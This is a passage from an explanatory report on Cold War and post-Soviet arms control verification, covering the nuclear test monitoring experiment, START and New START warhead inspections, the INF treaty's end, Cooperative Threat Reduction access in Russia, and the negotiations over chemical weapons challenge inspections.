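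The Soviet Union had conducted its last test seven weeks earlier. Soviet teams took tons of cable, tubing and instruments to Nevada and monitored two American tests before the United States also stopped testing in 1992. The Americans planned to monitor two Soviet tests in 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the On-Site Inspection Agency's history, but neither took place. Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk site that August, and Gorbachev announced a testing moratorium in October.

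The promised talks on tighter test limits did not follow either. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests* reported in 1988 that, after ratification, the administration would discuss lowering the 150-kiloton limit and capping the number of tests. When President George H. W. Bush submitted the treaties in 1990, his administration said it would need to see them in operation for an unspecified period before such talks.

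### Was the dispute really about measurement?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration used CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. Both had a stake in the seismic alternative, since Van der Vink worked for the university consortium with stations in the Soviet Union and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council. But their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban. He wrote in September 1988 that some in the government regarded CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues", because the longer the two sides spent on it, the easier it would be to resist a ban. Gordon (1986), in *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute*, reported that the CIA and the Department of Energy had criticized the administration's monitoring plan.

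Suspicion of Soviet testing had some basis. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued in 1984 that the Soviets had nearly doubled the yields of their tests within a year of the United States deciding to halve its yield estimates. The Soviets may have been trying to see how much Washington would overlook, but they may equally have begun to use the full 150 kilotons they were allowed. Statistical studies, including one by the Livermore weapons laboratory, found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with that limit. Ifft wrote two decades later that he still did not know whether any Soviet test had exceeded it.

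Later evidence favoured the seismologists. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past explosions. Ringdal (1989) found an excellent match with Norwegian seismic readings for four of them, but warned that four were too few for a firm conclusion. The American government refused to release the yields Moscow had given it, although Moscow had agreed to publication, according to van der Vink and Paine. If the American government had mainly wanted to settle the technical question, it would have had good reason to publish them.

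Moscow had its own political reasons for accepting CORRTEX. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that, after the testing halt failed to change Washington's position, Soviet negotiators did not want to offend the US administration because they needed its agreement on long-range missiles and conventional forces. Van der Vink and Paine also suspect that Soviet bomb designers, like their American counterparts, liked CORRTEX because it diverted pressure for a complete ban.

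The scientists' stations worked and started two years before the Joint Verification Experiment, but no test limit followed because the White House did not want the one they were best suited to verify. The official experiment led to a treaty because both leaders had already committed to fixing one. The limit was also easy to accept. Before it took effect in 1976, American weapons designers had collected the data they needed for their next large warheads, and they assumed the Soviets had done the same. Proposals for joint AI tests would face a harder problem if the governments had not yet agreed on what to limit.

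The experiment still addressed a Soviet concern that a summit could not. Soviet officials had asked for proof that CORRTEX would not reveal bomb designs, and the most convincing proof was to use it beside a real bomb while their own security staff watched. The trial may also have made it easier for Washington to soften its accusations. In February 1990 the administration no longer spoke of "likely" violations, only of past evidence suggesting that some tests had been too large.

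Several participants thought the personal contact mattered most. In a recollection published in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Mikhailov and his colleagues may have overrated their own work, but later cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories did grow out of these meetings.

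### Rehearsing for START

Rehearsals for START had a more practical purpose. As the talks neared their end in 1991, the On-Site Inspection Agency began sending experienced inspectors and escorts to the American missile, bomber and submarine sites that the treaty would cover, where they looked for problems and then staged mock inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to exhibit their strategic weapons to each other early, but they signed that agreement on the same day as START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*. The exhibitions could help inspectors recognize the weapons, but they came too late to help negotiators reach the treaty. Practice chemical inspections, agreed in 1989, came earlier, while the worldwide chemical treaty was still under negotiation.

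The American mock inspections required no Soviet cooperation. They let base commanders learn what a foreign inspector might see in time to move or cover it. In 1987 the United States had proposed inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union before asking its own agencies what foreign inspectors might see at American sites, and it had to withdraw much of the proposal after hearing their answers.

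## How far did START inspections go, and why did they end?

Those American bases were rehearsing for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which let foreign inspectors examine long-range nuclear weapons that were staying in service. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 31 July 1991, and it took effect in December 1994. Its inspectors went to working silo fields, submarine bases and bomber airfields.

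### Counting weapons that stay in service

START began with an exchange of data, because inspectors checking permitted weapons need declared figures to compare them with. Each side told the other the number, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers. Both sides updated this data every six months and sent notices of changes in between. Inspectors then checked a sample against the declarations.

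The United States Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* sets out the rules for 12 kinds of inspection and exhibition, in addition to the factory monitoring at Votkinsk. After the first months, the main ones were warhead counts and data update inspections, which compared a site with its latest declaration. Each side could carry out ten warhead counts and 15 data update inspections a year. When inspectors chose a road-mobile missile base for a data update inspection, the host had 24 hours to bring the launchers back from the field. The inspectors then picked one part of the base to search and could read an identifying number on each missile.

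START also had "suspect-site inspections", but these applied only to missile plants that the two sides had listed, and each one counted against the quota of data update inspections. Neither country had to open a site it had not declared, so START, like INF, had no challenge inspections.

Each side also learned from the other's missile tests. A missile on a test flight radios back measurements such as its acceleration, and the other side's intelligence services try to intercept them. START banned most encryption of these signals and required each side to hand over recordings.

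The test data mattered because START limited each side to 6,000 warheads but counted a fixed number for each type of missile, not the warheads on each one. For some new types, the treaty text reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor sets a minimum, which is 40 percent of the weight the missile can carry, divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it and rounded down. (A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it comes back through the atmosphere.) For example, if a missile could carry 1,200 kilograms and its lightest reentry vehicle weighed 100, the result would be 4.8, and the missile would count as carrying at least four warheads. This rule prevented a country from building a missile with room for several warheads and declaring that it carried only one.

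### One warhead count

When American inspectors came to count the warheads on a Russian missile in a silo, the notice and travel times were the same as for an INF short-notice visit, and the team leader again named the base only after landing. Within an hour of that announcement, base personnel had to stop any work that could change the count. For example, they could not open closed silo doors or start removing the front section of a missile, which holds the reentry vehicles.

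When the inspection team reached the base, the escorts handed over a diagram of the silos and the team leader chose one. If the escorts said it was empty, the leader chose another and could send up to four inspectors to check the first. The host then had up to eight hours to take the team to the chosen silo.

According to the United States Department of State's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, the inspectors next stood within 50 metres of the silo and watched its rim as the door opened. The escorts had to show them that no vehicle arriving or leaving carried a reentry vehicle. If the crew detached the front section inside the silo and lifted it out, two inspectors could look down the shaft for one minute to confirm that the whole section had been removed. The inspectors searched the van before the crew loaded the front section, kept the van in sight as they followed it to the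 viewing building, and searched it again after unloading.

Technicians removed the missile's nose shroud out of the inspectors' sight, in a room the inspectors had already searched and whose exits they watched or sealed. The technicians could then cover the reentry vehicles and the platform that held them. The inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure any hard ones, which made it difficult to hide two warheads under a cover meant for one.

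The inspectors then had up to 15 minutes to look from a spot the escorts had chosen, no more than five metres away. They could count the covered objects, but the covers hid the shape of the reentry vehicles and how they were mounted. If the escorts claimed that an object was not a reentry vehicle, they had to prove it. Afterwards the inspectors could search the room and the empty shroud for anything the technicians had taken off.

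The two sides had about four hours to complete the inspection report. If a question remained about an object or building, the escorts photographed it for both sides, as under INF.

This is managed access at its most successful, because inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than START assigned to its type. The covers hid almost everything else, and could even hide that the missile carried fewer warheads than that.

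### Fewer visits under New START

START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes its verification system as cheaper and less complex than START I's.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead limit | 6,000, using a fixed number for each missile type | 1,550 deployed, using the actual number on each missile |
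| Inspections | 12 kinds, including exhibitions | Two kinds, plus exhibitions |
| Main yearly quotas | 10 warhead counts and 15 data updates | 10 Type One (bases with deployed weapons) and 8 Type Two (other sites) |
| Identifying numbers | Mobile missiles | All long-range missiles and bombers |
| Factory monitoring | Resident inspectors | None |
| Test data | Nearly all flight tests | Up to five flights a year |

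A Type One inspection under New START combined a warhead count with a check of the base's declared data, which START had treated as separate visits, so the cut in the number of inspections was smaller than it looks. New START was also stricter in one respect, as it was the first treaty to verify actual warhead numbers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and inspectors checked one missile of their choice. They could also use a neutron detector to test objects that the host said were non-nuclear.

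In 2011 each country carried out 18 inspections, the yearly maximum, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The department later counted 328 inspections by the two countries before the visits stopped in 2020. Their combined quota for nine full years was 324, so both sides used practically every inspection they were allowed.

### INF without inspectors

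The INF Treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but its inspections ended in 2001, after the agreed 13 years. From then on, each side relied on its satellites and other intelligence to tell whether the other was building banned missiles.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied having such a missile. In late 2017 Washington identified it as the 9M729. Moscow then acknowledged the missile but said its range was 480 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500.

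Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the American case in November 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test might look legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile that could fly a prohibited distance.

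In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and foreign officers a launcher and what it said was the missile's container. American officials stayed away because a static display couldn't show the missile's range. Russia complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, and it ended when the withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

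The old INF inspections might well have missed the 9M729, although the dispute over it is sometimes used to argue for permanent inspection. Inspectors visited only sites listed in the treaty and did not attend flight tests, where the evidence was. Returning to the listed sites would have helped only if Russia had kept the new missiles there. Inspection might have let Washington check the Russian explanation, but only if Russia had let inspectors examine the missile's fuel tank and engine, which is much more access to a modern weapon than START ever required.

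In *No Losers*, Perkovich accepts that Russia cheated on the INF Treaty and suggests why. When the military balance shifts after a treaty is signed, the side that the shift has hurt may want to cheat or leave. INF bound only the United States and the former Soviet states, while China and other countries near Russia were free to build the same kind of missile. Trump also cited Chinese missiles when he announced the American withdrawal, so both governments shared this grievance.

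### How the New START visits stopped

In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused New START inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in early 2021, but inspections did not resume. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that August it refused when the United States tried to restart inspections. In November Russia postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and on 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation.

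Russia's foreign ministry first said that resuming inspections would benefit only the Americans, because Western sanctions, including closed airspace and visa problems, kept Russian inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States answered that nothing prevented the Russians from coming. Putin gave a broader explanation in February 2023, saying that the West wanted to defeat Russia strategically and was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while also asking to inspect them.

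Two willing governments could have resolved the sanctions problem with a few visas and a flight permit. Putin's objection is harder to dismiss, since Ukrainian drones had struck the Engels bomber base in December 2022. But satellites can photograph bombers parked in the open, so a visit by ten American inspectors would have added little for anyone choosing targets. The Center describes the provocations as imagined and says the suspension confirmed what was already Russian policy.

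Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits during the suspension. In June 2023 the State Department called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, and complained that Russia was also withholding data and notices of weapons movements. The United States stopped most of its own notices and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Reciprocity, which had given each government a reason to treat the other's inspectors well at Votkinsk and Magna, now led each to respond to the other's refusals with its own.

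### Nothing in its place

On 22 September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

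The six months produced no agreement. *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported in August that Washington had wanted a better treaty that included China, and quoted a source saying that no dialogue was under way. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed American military plans. In *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), he told the state news agency Sputnik that Washington was ready to use what the agency translated as its "breakaway nuclear capability". He probably meant the stored warheads that the United States could put back on its missiles. Russia has stored warheads too, though the United States does want to be free of the limits.

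Moscow's position has been inconsistent. In September 2026 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). On 20 November the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or with China as well. Kommersant (2026) also reported his view that it would be rash to judge stability by nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapon were appearing.

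Ryabkov was speaking the day after Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they announced no arms control talks. In a small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's long-standing condition that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up. As of December 2026, no treaty limits American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and neither country inspects the other's.

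### What the inspectors caught

The inspections exposed no major violation. On-site inspectors uncovered none of the Soviet and Russian breaches on Perkovich's list, which includes an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, a missile that violated the INF Treaty and the use of chemical weapons in assassinations. In January 2023 the United States found Russia noncompliant for refusing to admit inspectors, not for having too many warheads.

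A record of no detected cheating could mean that the inspections deterred it, that nobody wanted to cheat or that the inspectors missed it. The chance of missing it depends on its scale. In a hypothetical force of 200 missiles, 20 of which carry extra warheads, ten random counts in a year would have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and two years of counts about 88 percent. If only two missiles carried extra warheads, the chance in one year would be about 10 percent. Inspectors could therefore make large-scale cheating risky, while a few extra warheads would probably go undetected but would not affect a balance of 1,550 on each side. This applies only to missiles at declared bases, because finding a hidden force was a job for satellites.

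Deterrence of this kind probably worked, though no one can observe it. Most of the time the inspections provided routine reassurance. The State Department's 2012 update treated the data exchanges as the main source of its detailed picture of Russian forces and the inspections as a way to confirm the data. Without visits, the American government could still see silos and submarines, but it could not look under a missile's shroud to count the warheads. That matters more now that the limits are gone, because either side can add warheads to existing missiles without building anything visible to a satellite.

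### Which condition failed?

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders no longer find the lack of an agreement frightening enough. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis showed leaders the danger of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable has happened since. This may explain why nobody has hurried to replace New START, but it doesn't explain the end of the inspections very well. The test ban that followed the Cuban crisis had no inspectors, and Weisiger himself doubts that scares such as Able Archer changed governments' views on arms control. Leaders also still say they see the danger. The Shenzhen declaration repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement from Geneva that a nuclear war cannot be won. The five recognized nuclear powers had endorsed the same statement in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

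The United States and Russia were also still at parity when the inspections stopped, with both bound by the same limit. But by 2022 Russia had less interest in reassuring the United States. It was fighting a war in which it wanted Washington to worry about escalation, and Weisiger points out that Russian officials might see American uncertainty about their arsenal as an advantage. They could also withhold arms control as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. Inspections therefore became less attractive to Russia, even though its arsenal was unchanged and inspecting it was not much more dangerous than before.

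Parity matters more in explaining why the limits ended in 2026. The United States accepted an arsenal equal to Russia's while China's was small, but China is now expanding its forces quickly. Perkovich describes the American view that the United States must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, which would take a stronger force than either of them needs. Neither is likely to agree to that imbalance. He also blames American domestic politics, where any compromise with an adversary is politically damaging. That would be a serious obstacle to a new treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. It is a weaker explanation for Washington's silence in 2025, because Trump didn't need a Senate vote to accept Russia's offer to keep the limits for one more year.

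## Why did Russia open weapons facilities in the 1990s, and what did it keep closed?

While START inspectors counted the missiles Russia was keeping, the United States was also paying Russia to destroy weapons it no longer wanted and to guard the rest. This work began after a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar feared that someone might steal, sell or use Soviet weapons as the state fell apart. That November, Congress let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help transport, store and destroy them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

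When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited about 27,000 nuclear weapons, according to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the Pentagon's history of the program. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, heavy surveillance of workers and severe punishments, and much of that system was breaking down. At one former biological weapons site, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, photographed a storeroom of dangerous pathogens secured by a lock and a piece of string pressed into wax.

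Presidents George Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed an agreement in June 1992 that covered the whole program, which became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction. Russia asked for particular kinds of help, and American officials wanted to see what they were paying for. Russia got no matching right to inspect American weapons.

### Missiles, submarines and nerve gas

Access was easiest where the weapons were due to be destroyed. The United States paid to destroy silos, missiles, bombers and submarines that Russia had to give up under START, and the treaty's inspectors already had access to them. According to Harahan, hundreds of American officials took part, some living in the former Soviet states and others visiting often. Nunn and Lugar also visited missile and submarine destruction sites.

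In their foreword to Harahan's book, the two senators credit the program with eliminating more than 2,500 missiles, 33 submarines and 155 bombers across the former Soviet Union, and with deactivating more than 7,600 strategic warheads. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up all their nuclear weapons. Between 1992 and 2003 Congress approved $6.4 billion for this program and related ones. Some of the money was wasted. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that two failed projects in Russia had cost almost $200 million, including a rocket-fuel disposal plant that nobody ever used.

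Russia also had to destroy 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A depot at Shchuchye held about 5,600 tons, mostly nerve agent, in about two million shells and warheads, including some shells that one person could carry. The United States agreed to build a destruction plant nearby, at an estimated cost of $750 million, and added fences and sensors around the depot.

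GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) reports that American officials had good access to the depot, which they attributed to Russia having already declared these weapons and letting international inspectors visit them. But Russian officials were slow to provide detailed specifications of the shells, which American engineers needed to design machinery that could drain them safely. This contributed to a ten-month delay in the plant's design. A government may still want to keep the details of a weapon secret after agreeing to destroy it.

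### The plutonium store at Mayak

Russian officials said in the early 1990s that they might have to slow the dismantling of warheads because they lacked secure storage for the plutonium and uranium. The United States agreed to help build a store at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals. It first planned to pay half the cost, up to $275 million. Because Russia could not pay its share, by 1999 the United States expected to pay $413 million, about 90 percent of the cost, for a store half the planned size.

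GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999) describes a draft agreement on access. Americans would inspect the store six times a year and copy data from the sensors that tracked incoming containers. Each year they could choose up to 120 of the roughly 3,000 storage shafts at random, check the tags on the containers against Russian records and scan one container from each shaft. If containers were missing from 30 shafts, checking 120 would have about a 70 percent chance of including at least one of those shafts. Russia would also promise not to remove material, except in an emergency, without first negotiating assurances that the material would not be used in weapons again.

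The United States wanted proof that the plutonium sent to Mayak came from dismantled warheads, and the shape of a plutonium component was part of the evidence. Russia planned to reshape every component before sending it and refused to let Americans measure any of them first. Russian negotiators said the measurements would reveal sensitive information, and pointed out that the United States was not paying for any work at the reshaping plant. They did agree to measurements to confirm that the plutonium was weapons-grade.

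Under those terms, the United States could be fairly sure that up to 50 tons of plutonium, enough for more than 6,200 weapons, was in safe storage, but it could not confirm that Russia had dismantled any warheads to supply it. The INF Treaty had also left the dismantling of warheads unverified.

### No entry at the assembly plants

The Department of Energy was trying to protect another 600 tons or so of plutonium and highly enriched uranium at sites across Russia. Scientists from the American and Russian weapons laboratories had first worked together on the Joint Verification Experiment. By 1996, they were running their own program to protect nuclear material, alongside a slower one between the two governments.

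How far the Americans got depended on the kind of site, as GAO found in 2003.

| Sites in Russia | Number | American security work by early 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and naval fuel sites | 110 buildings | Finished at 85 |
| Nuclear weapons complex | 133 buildings | Finished at 14; no access to 98 |
| Navy warhead sites | 36 sites | First improvements made at 33 |
| Defence ministry warhead stores | 52 locations | Fencing supplied, about a third of it installed |
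| Chemical weapons depots | 7 depots | Nearly finished at 2 |
| Biological sites with joint research | 49 sites | Outer security improved at 2 |

Russia was most restrictive at the four plants that assemble and take apart its warheads. The Department of Energy had hoped to begin preliminary work there in 2001 but had not started at any of them by January 2003. Officials in the weapons complex told the auditors that Americans would probably never enter the most sensitive areas. An access agreement signed in September 2001 made little difference. The Russian atomic energy ministry used it to turn the auditors away from two sites because their names were not on the list of approved visitors.

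The two governments tried some ways around the limits on access. At Snezhinsk, home of one of Russia's two main weapons laboratories, the Americans used photographs and video to assess part of a building they could not enter. They had already spent about $1 million protecting another building there without going inside. A later policy would have forbidden that spending.

Uranium sales gave the United States a little more access. Russia had agreed to turn 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons into reactor fuel for the United States. The fuel supplied about 10 percent of American electricity for years, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard website. American monitors worked at four processing plants in closed cities, but GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that they could not visit the places where Russia dismantled the warheads.

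Shared fear of theft is hard to reconcile with this pattern. Both governments worried about theft, and the weapons complex held most of the material that terrorists could use. The Americans placed much of what they could not reach in their highest risk category. If fear of theft had determined access, Russia would have opened those buildings first. Instead, it opened the sites where visitors would learn least about its weapons, and it offered the most help with material that it was selling or no longer needed for military purposes.

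The navy was a partial exception. It asked for American help in 1998 and allowed work even at piers where submarines carried live nuclear weapons. By contrast, the defence ministry directorate responsible for warhead storage accepted 123 kilometres of American fencing but would not say where the fencing was installed. American officials suggested that the navy found the Energy Department's civilian experts easier to admit than Pentagon staff, or that Russian law treated long-term stores as more secret than working bases. Either way, the two parts of the Russian military responded differently to much the same danger from loose warheads.

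The United States also set limits. In January 2003 it stopped most further work at bases with deployed weapons, because better security might make Russia's nuclear forces more effective. Access to warhead storage sites improved after Russia's defence ministry signed an agreement that February. By 2007 the Americans had finished work at 62 of 97 planned warhead sites, but GAO found that they still had no agreed way to return to 44 sites to check whether the equipment was being maintained.

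### A visit for a visit

At biological sites, Britain and the United States wanted to find out whether Russia was breaking a treaty. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly built the world's largest germ weapons program, with about 60,000 staff. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the program's laboratories in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, confronted Gorbachev, who denied that the program existed but invited a joint team to visit.

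The team saw four institutes in January 1991, after long talks over access that gave the staff time to hide evidence. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At another institute, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. Moscow had asked for visits in return, and that December a Soviet team toured four American sites, where it saw decaying equipment from the program that President Nixon had ended in 1969. The Soviets said the United States was keeping its old capability in reserve.

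Yeltsin acknowledged in early 1992 that Russia had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, and in April he banned further violations. After another source reported that the work was continuing, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a joint statement in Moscow that September. It allowed visits to non-military sites at any time, with unrestricted access except where commercial secrets had to be protected. Working groups would arrange visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis", with sampling, interviews and recording, according to a State Department announcement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

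British and American officials visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. In February and March the Russians visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain, according to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament. The visitors to Russia found reinforced production buildings, chambers for testing germs as aerosols and space for weapon-filling lines. None of this proved the work was still going on. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspicious facilities, which the Russians would open only if the visitors gave up other sites on their list.

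Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets and agreed to the visits only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. One of them, in Indiana, had been set up to make anthrax during the Second World War and had been derelict for decades.

The three governments never agreed on how to visit military laboratories. Yeltsin's government promised in May 1995 to open its own that August, but Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, reported that no visit had taken place by the following May. The talks had stopped by then. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to his American counterpart about the matter but got no reply.

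Reciprocity had helped at Votkinsk and Magna because both countries were giving up the same kind of missile and wanted to confirm it. In the biological case, only one government was accused. Return visits by Russian teams let Russia make accusations of its own, drew attention away from its laboratories, and turned the American drug industry against inspections. Still, Russia might have allowed no visits without this arrangement, because the directors of secret institutes were more likely to admit visitors if they could say that the Americans had to do the same. Leitenberg blames the failure mainly on Russian leaders, who he thinks were in no hurry to eliminate what remained of the program. He is probably right, since the military laboratories stayed closed even after Russian teams had made their visits.

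The old deception also made it harder for the United States to help. According to Pentagon officials, the Russian health ministry kept Americans out of its plague institutes because accepting security aid might look like an admission that the institutes had worked on weapons. Russia had nothing similar to hide at Shchuchye, where it had declared the weapons.

### When Russia no longer needed the help

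Russia announced in 2012 that it would not renew the 1992 agreement on the old terms, and most of the remaining work wound down after the agreement expired in June 2013. The two countries could still cooperate on some nuclear security under a separate accord, but by late 2015 the Congressional Research Service described cooperation as nearly over.

Russian officials had long complained that American visits put state secrets at risk. The Americans replied that they could not pay for work without confirming that it had been done, and that at warhead stores they needed to see only fences, gates and guard posts, not the bunkers. This answered only part of the complaint, because to design a good security system, the visitors first had to study how an intruder might get past the existing one. A Russian general had good reason to keep that study out of American hands.

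Russia feared spying in the 1990s too but took the money anyway, so that fear doesn't explain the timing. Its government was weak then, and American money made one-sided access tolerable. By 2012 the government was stronger and could pay for the work itself. Much of the most urgent dismantling was finished, and the danger of a collapsing state losing control of its weapons had passed, so Russia had less reason to accept one-sided access.

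Gallagher recalls in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that many supporters of arms control decided in the 1990s that projects like these would reduce nuclear dangers faster than treaties. The projects did work quickly, at least where Russia wanted help, but the access lasted only as long as Russia wanted the aid. American inspectors kept visiting Russian missile sites for almost seven more years under New START, which gave each country the same rights at the other's bases.

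## How did Washington and Moscow come to accept chemical weapons inspections on demand?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993 and in force since April 1997, lets any member call for an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at sites that member has not declared. Neither the INF Treaty nor START gave inspectors this right. The convention's negotiators thought they needed it because a nerve agent factory looks much like a pesticide plant from above, so satellites could do little to enforce a ban.

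### An open invitation to government property

The talks took place in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of about 40 states. The Soviet Union held for years that a government could refuse any request for an inspection. By early 1984 it had accepted permanent inspectors at the plants where countries would destroy their declared stocks, but it had not accepted any right to search for hidden stocks.

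On 18 April 1984, US Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990) explains its main provision, which Washington called an "open invitation". On 48 hours' notice, inspectors could enter any site that a government owned or controlled. The government could refuse them only at other sites, a distinction the Americans made because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects private property from unreasonable searches. A panel of five countries, including both superpowers, would decide whether each inspection went ahead.

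A 1984 Soviet pamphlet, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive as *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, pointed out that under these terms inspectors could enter any such facility in the Soviet Union, because the government owned them all, while most American chemical companies were private and could turn inspectors away. According to the pamphlet, a State Department spokesman had no coherent reply when a reporter in Washington raised this problem. The pamphlet was propaganda, and it also claimed that the Americans wanted to wreck the talks so that Congress would pay for new chemical weapons. But its objection was sound, because the same terms would have opened far more of the Soviet Union than of the United States to inspection.

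Washington partly conceded the point in April 1986 by extending the draft to private sites that supplied goods or services to a government. Moscow kept asking for it to cover all private sites, including the foreign plants of American companies.

### Moscow accepts

Britain suggested a compromise in 1986. If national security prevented a government from fully opening a site, it could offer alternatives such as samples taken around the building or a view from outside. The United States did not support the idea.

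The Soviet position then changed within a few months. In February 1987 Moscow agreed to identify its chemical weapons stores and let international inspectors visit them once a treaty was in force. In March it admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons, and in April it announced that it had stopped making them. In August Shevardnadze accepted challenge inspections at short notice with no right of refusal. Moscow soon went beyond the British compromise by accepting, with some reservations, the American demand for full access within 48 hours. At about the same time, Reagan was cutting back his own demand for challenge inspections under the INF Treaty.

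That October the Soviets showed their munitions to about 130 representatives of 51 states at Shikhany, a chemical weapons site on the Volga. They put their stockpile at no more than 50,000 tons. NATO estimates had reached 300,000 tons and sometimes 700,000, but by the end of 1989 the United States had reportedly lowered its estimate to about 50,000. Bernauer attributes the change in policy mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union and its allies. In January 1989 Shevardnadze said of his country's delay, "yes, we did wait too long".

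### Washington has second thoughts

Once the Soviet Union had agreed, American officials had to consider what a Soviet request might expose. In *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Harris, Carus and Meselson, 1991), Elisa Harris of the Brookings Institution reports that some of the strongest opposition came from the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies, which felt that certain sites could not admit Soviet inspectors. The same institutions had objected to challenge inspections in the INF talks four years earlier.

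On 13 May 1991 Bush, now president, tried to speed up the negotiations so that the treaty would be finished by mid-1992. He gave up two unpopular American demands: the right to answer a chemical attack in kind, and the right to keep 2 percent of the stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. But the United States, with Britain, Japan and Australia, also proposed a much weaker form of challenge inspection. The two sides could negotiate over access for up to six and a half days, and the challenged state would have the final say on what inspectors saw.

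Colonel James Covington, the senior chemical officer on the American Joint Staff, explained the plan to army officers whose installations might one day be inspected. He argued that the United States had never really intended inspections "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal." That is partly right, since the 1984 draft exempted much private property. But the draft did not allow refusal at government sites, and the new plan did. France and Germany were the loudest critics of the change. China and many non-aligned countries, which had always disliked challenge inspections, were pleased.

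By 1992 the delegations were still far apart, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which the chairman of the talks wrote to accompany his draft. Some would give a challenged state only a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144 hours, and one suggestion was six months. One proposal would have let a government, in exceptional cases, offer only a flight over the site. Delegations also disagreed about who could stop a frivolous request. One group wanted inspections to go ahead only if two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council approved, while others thought only a consensus should block one.

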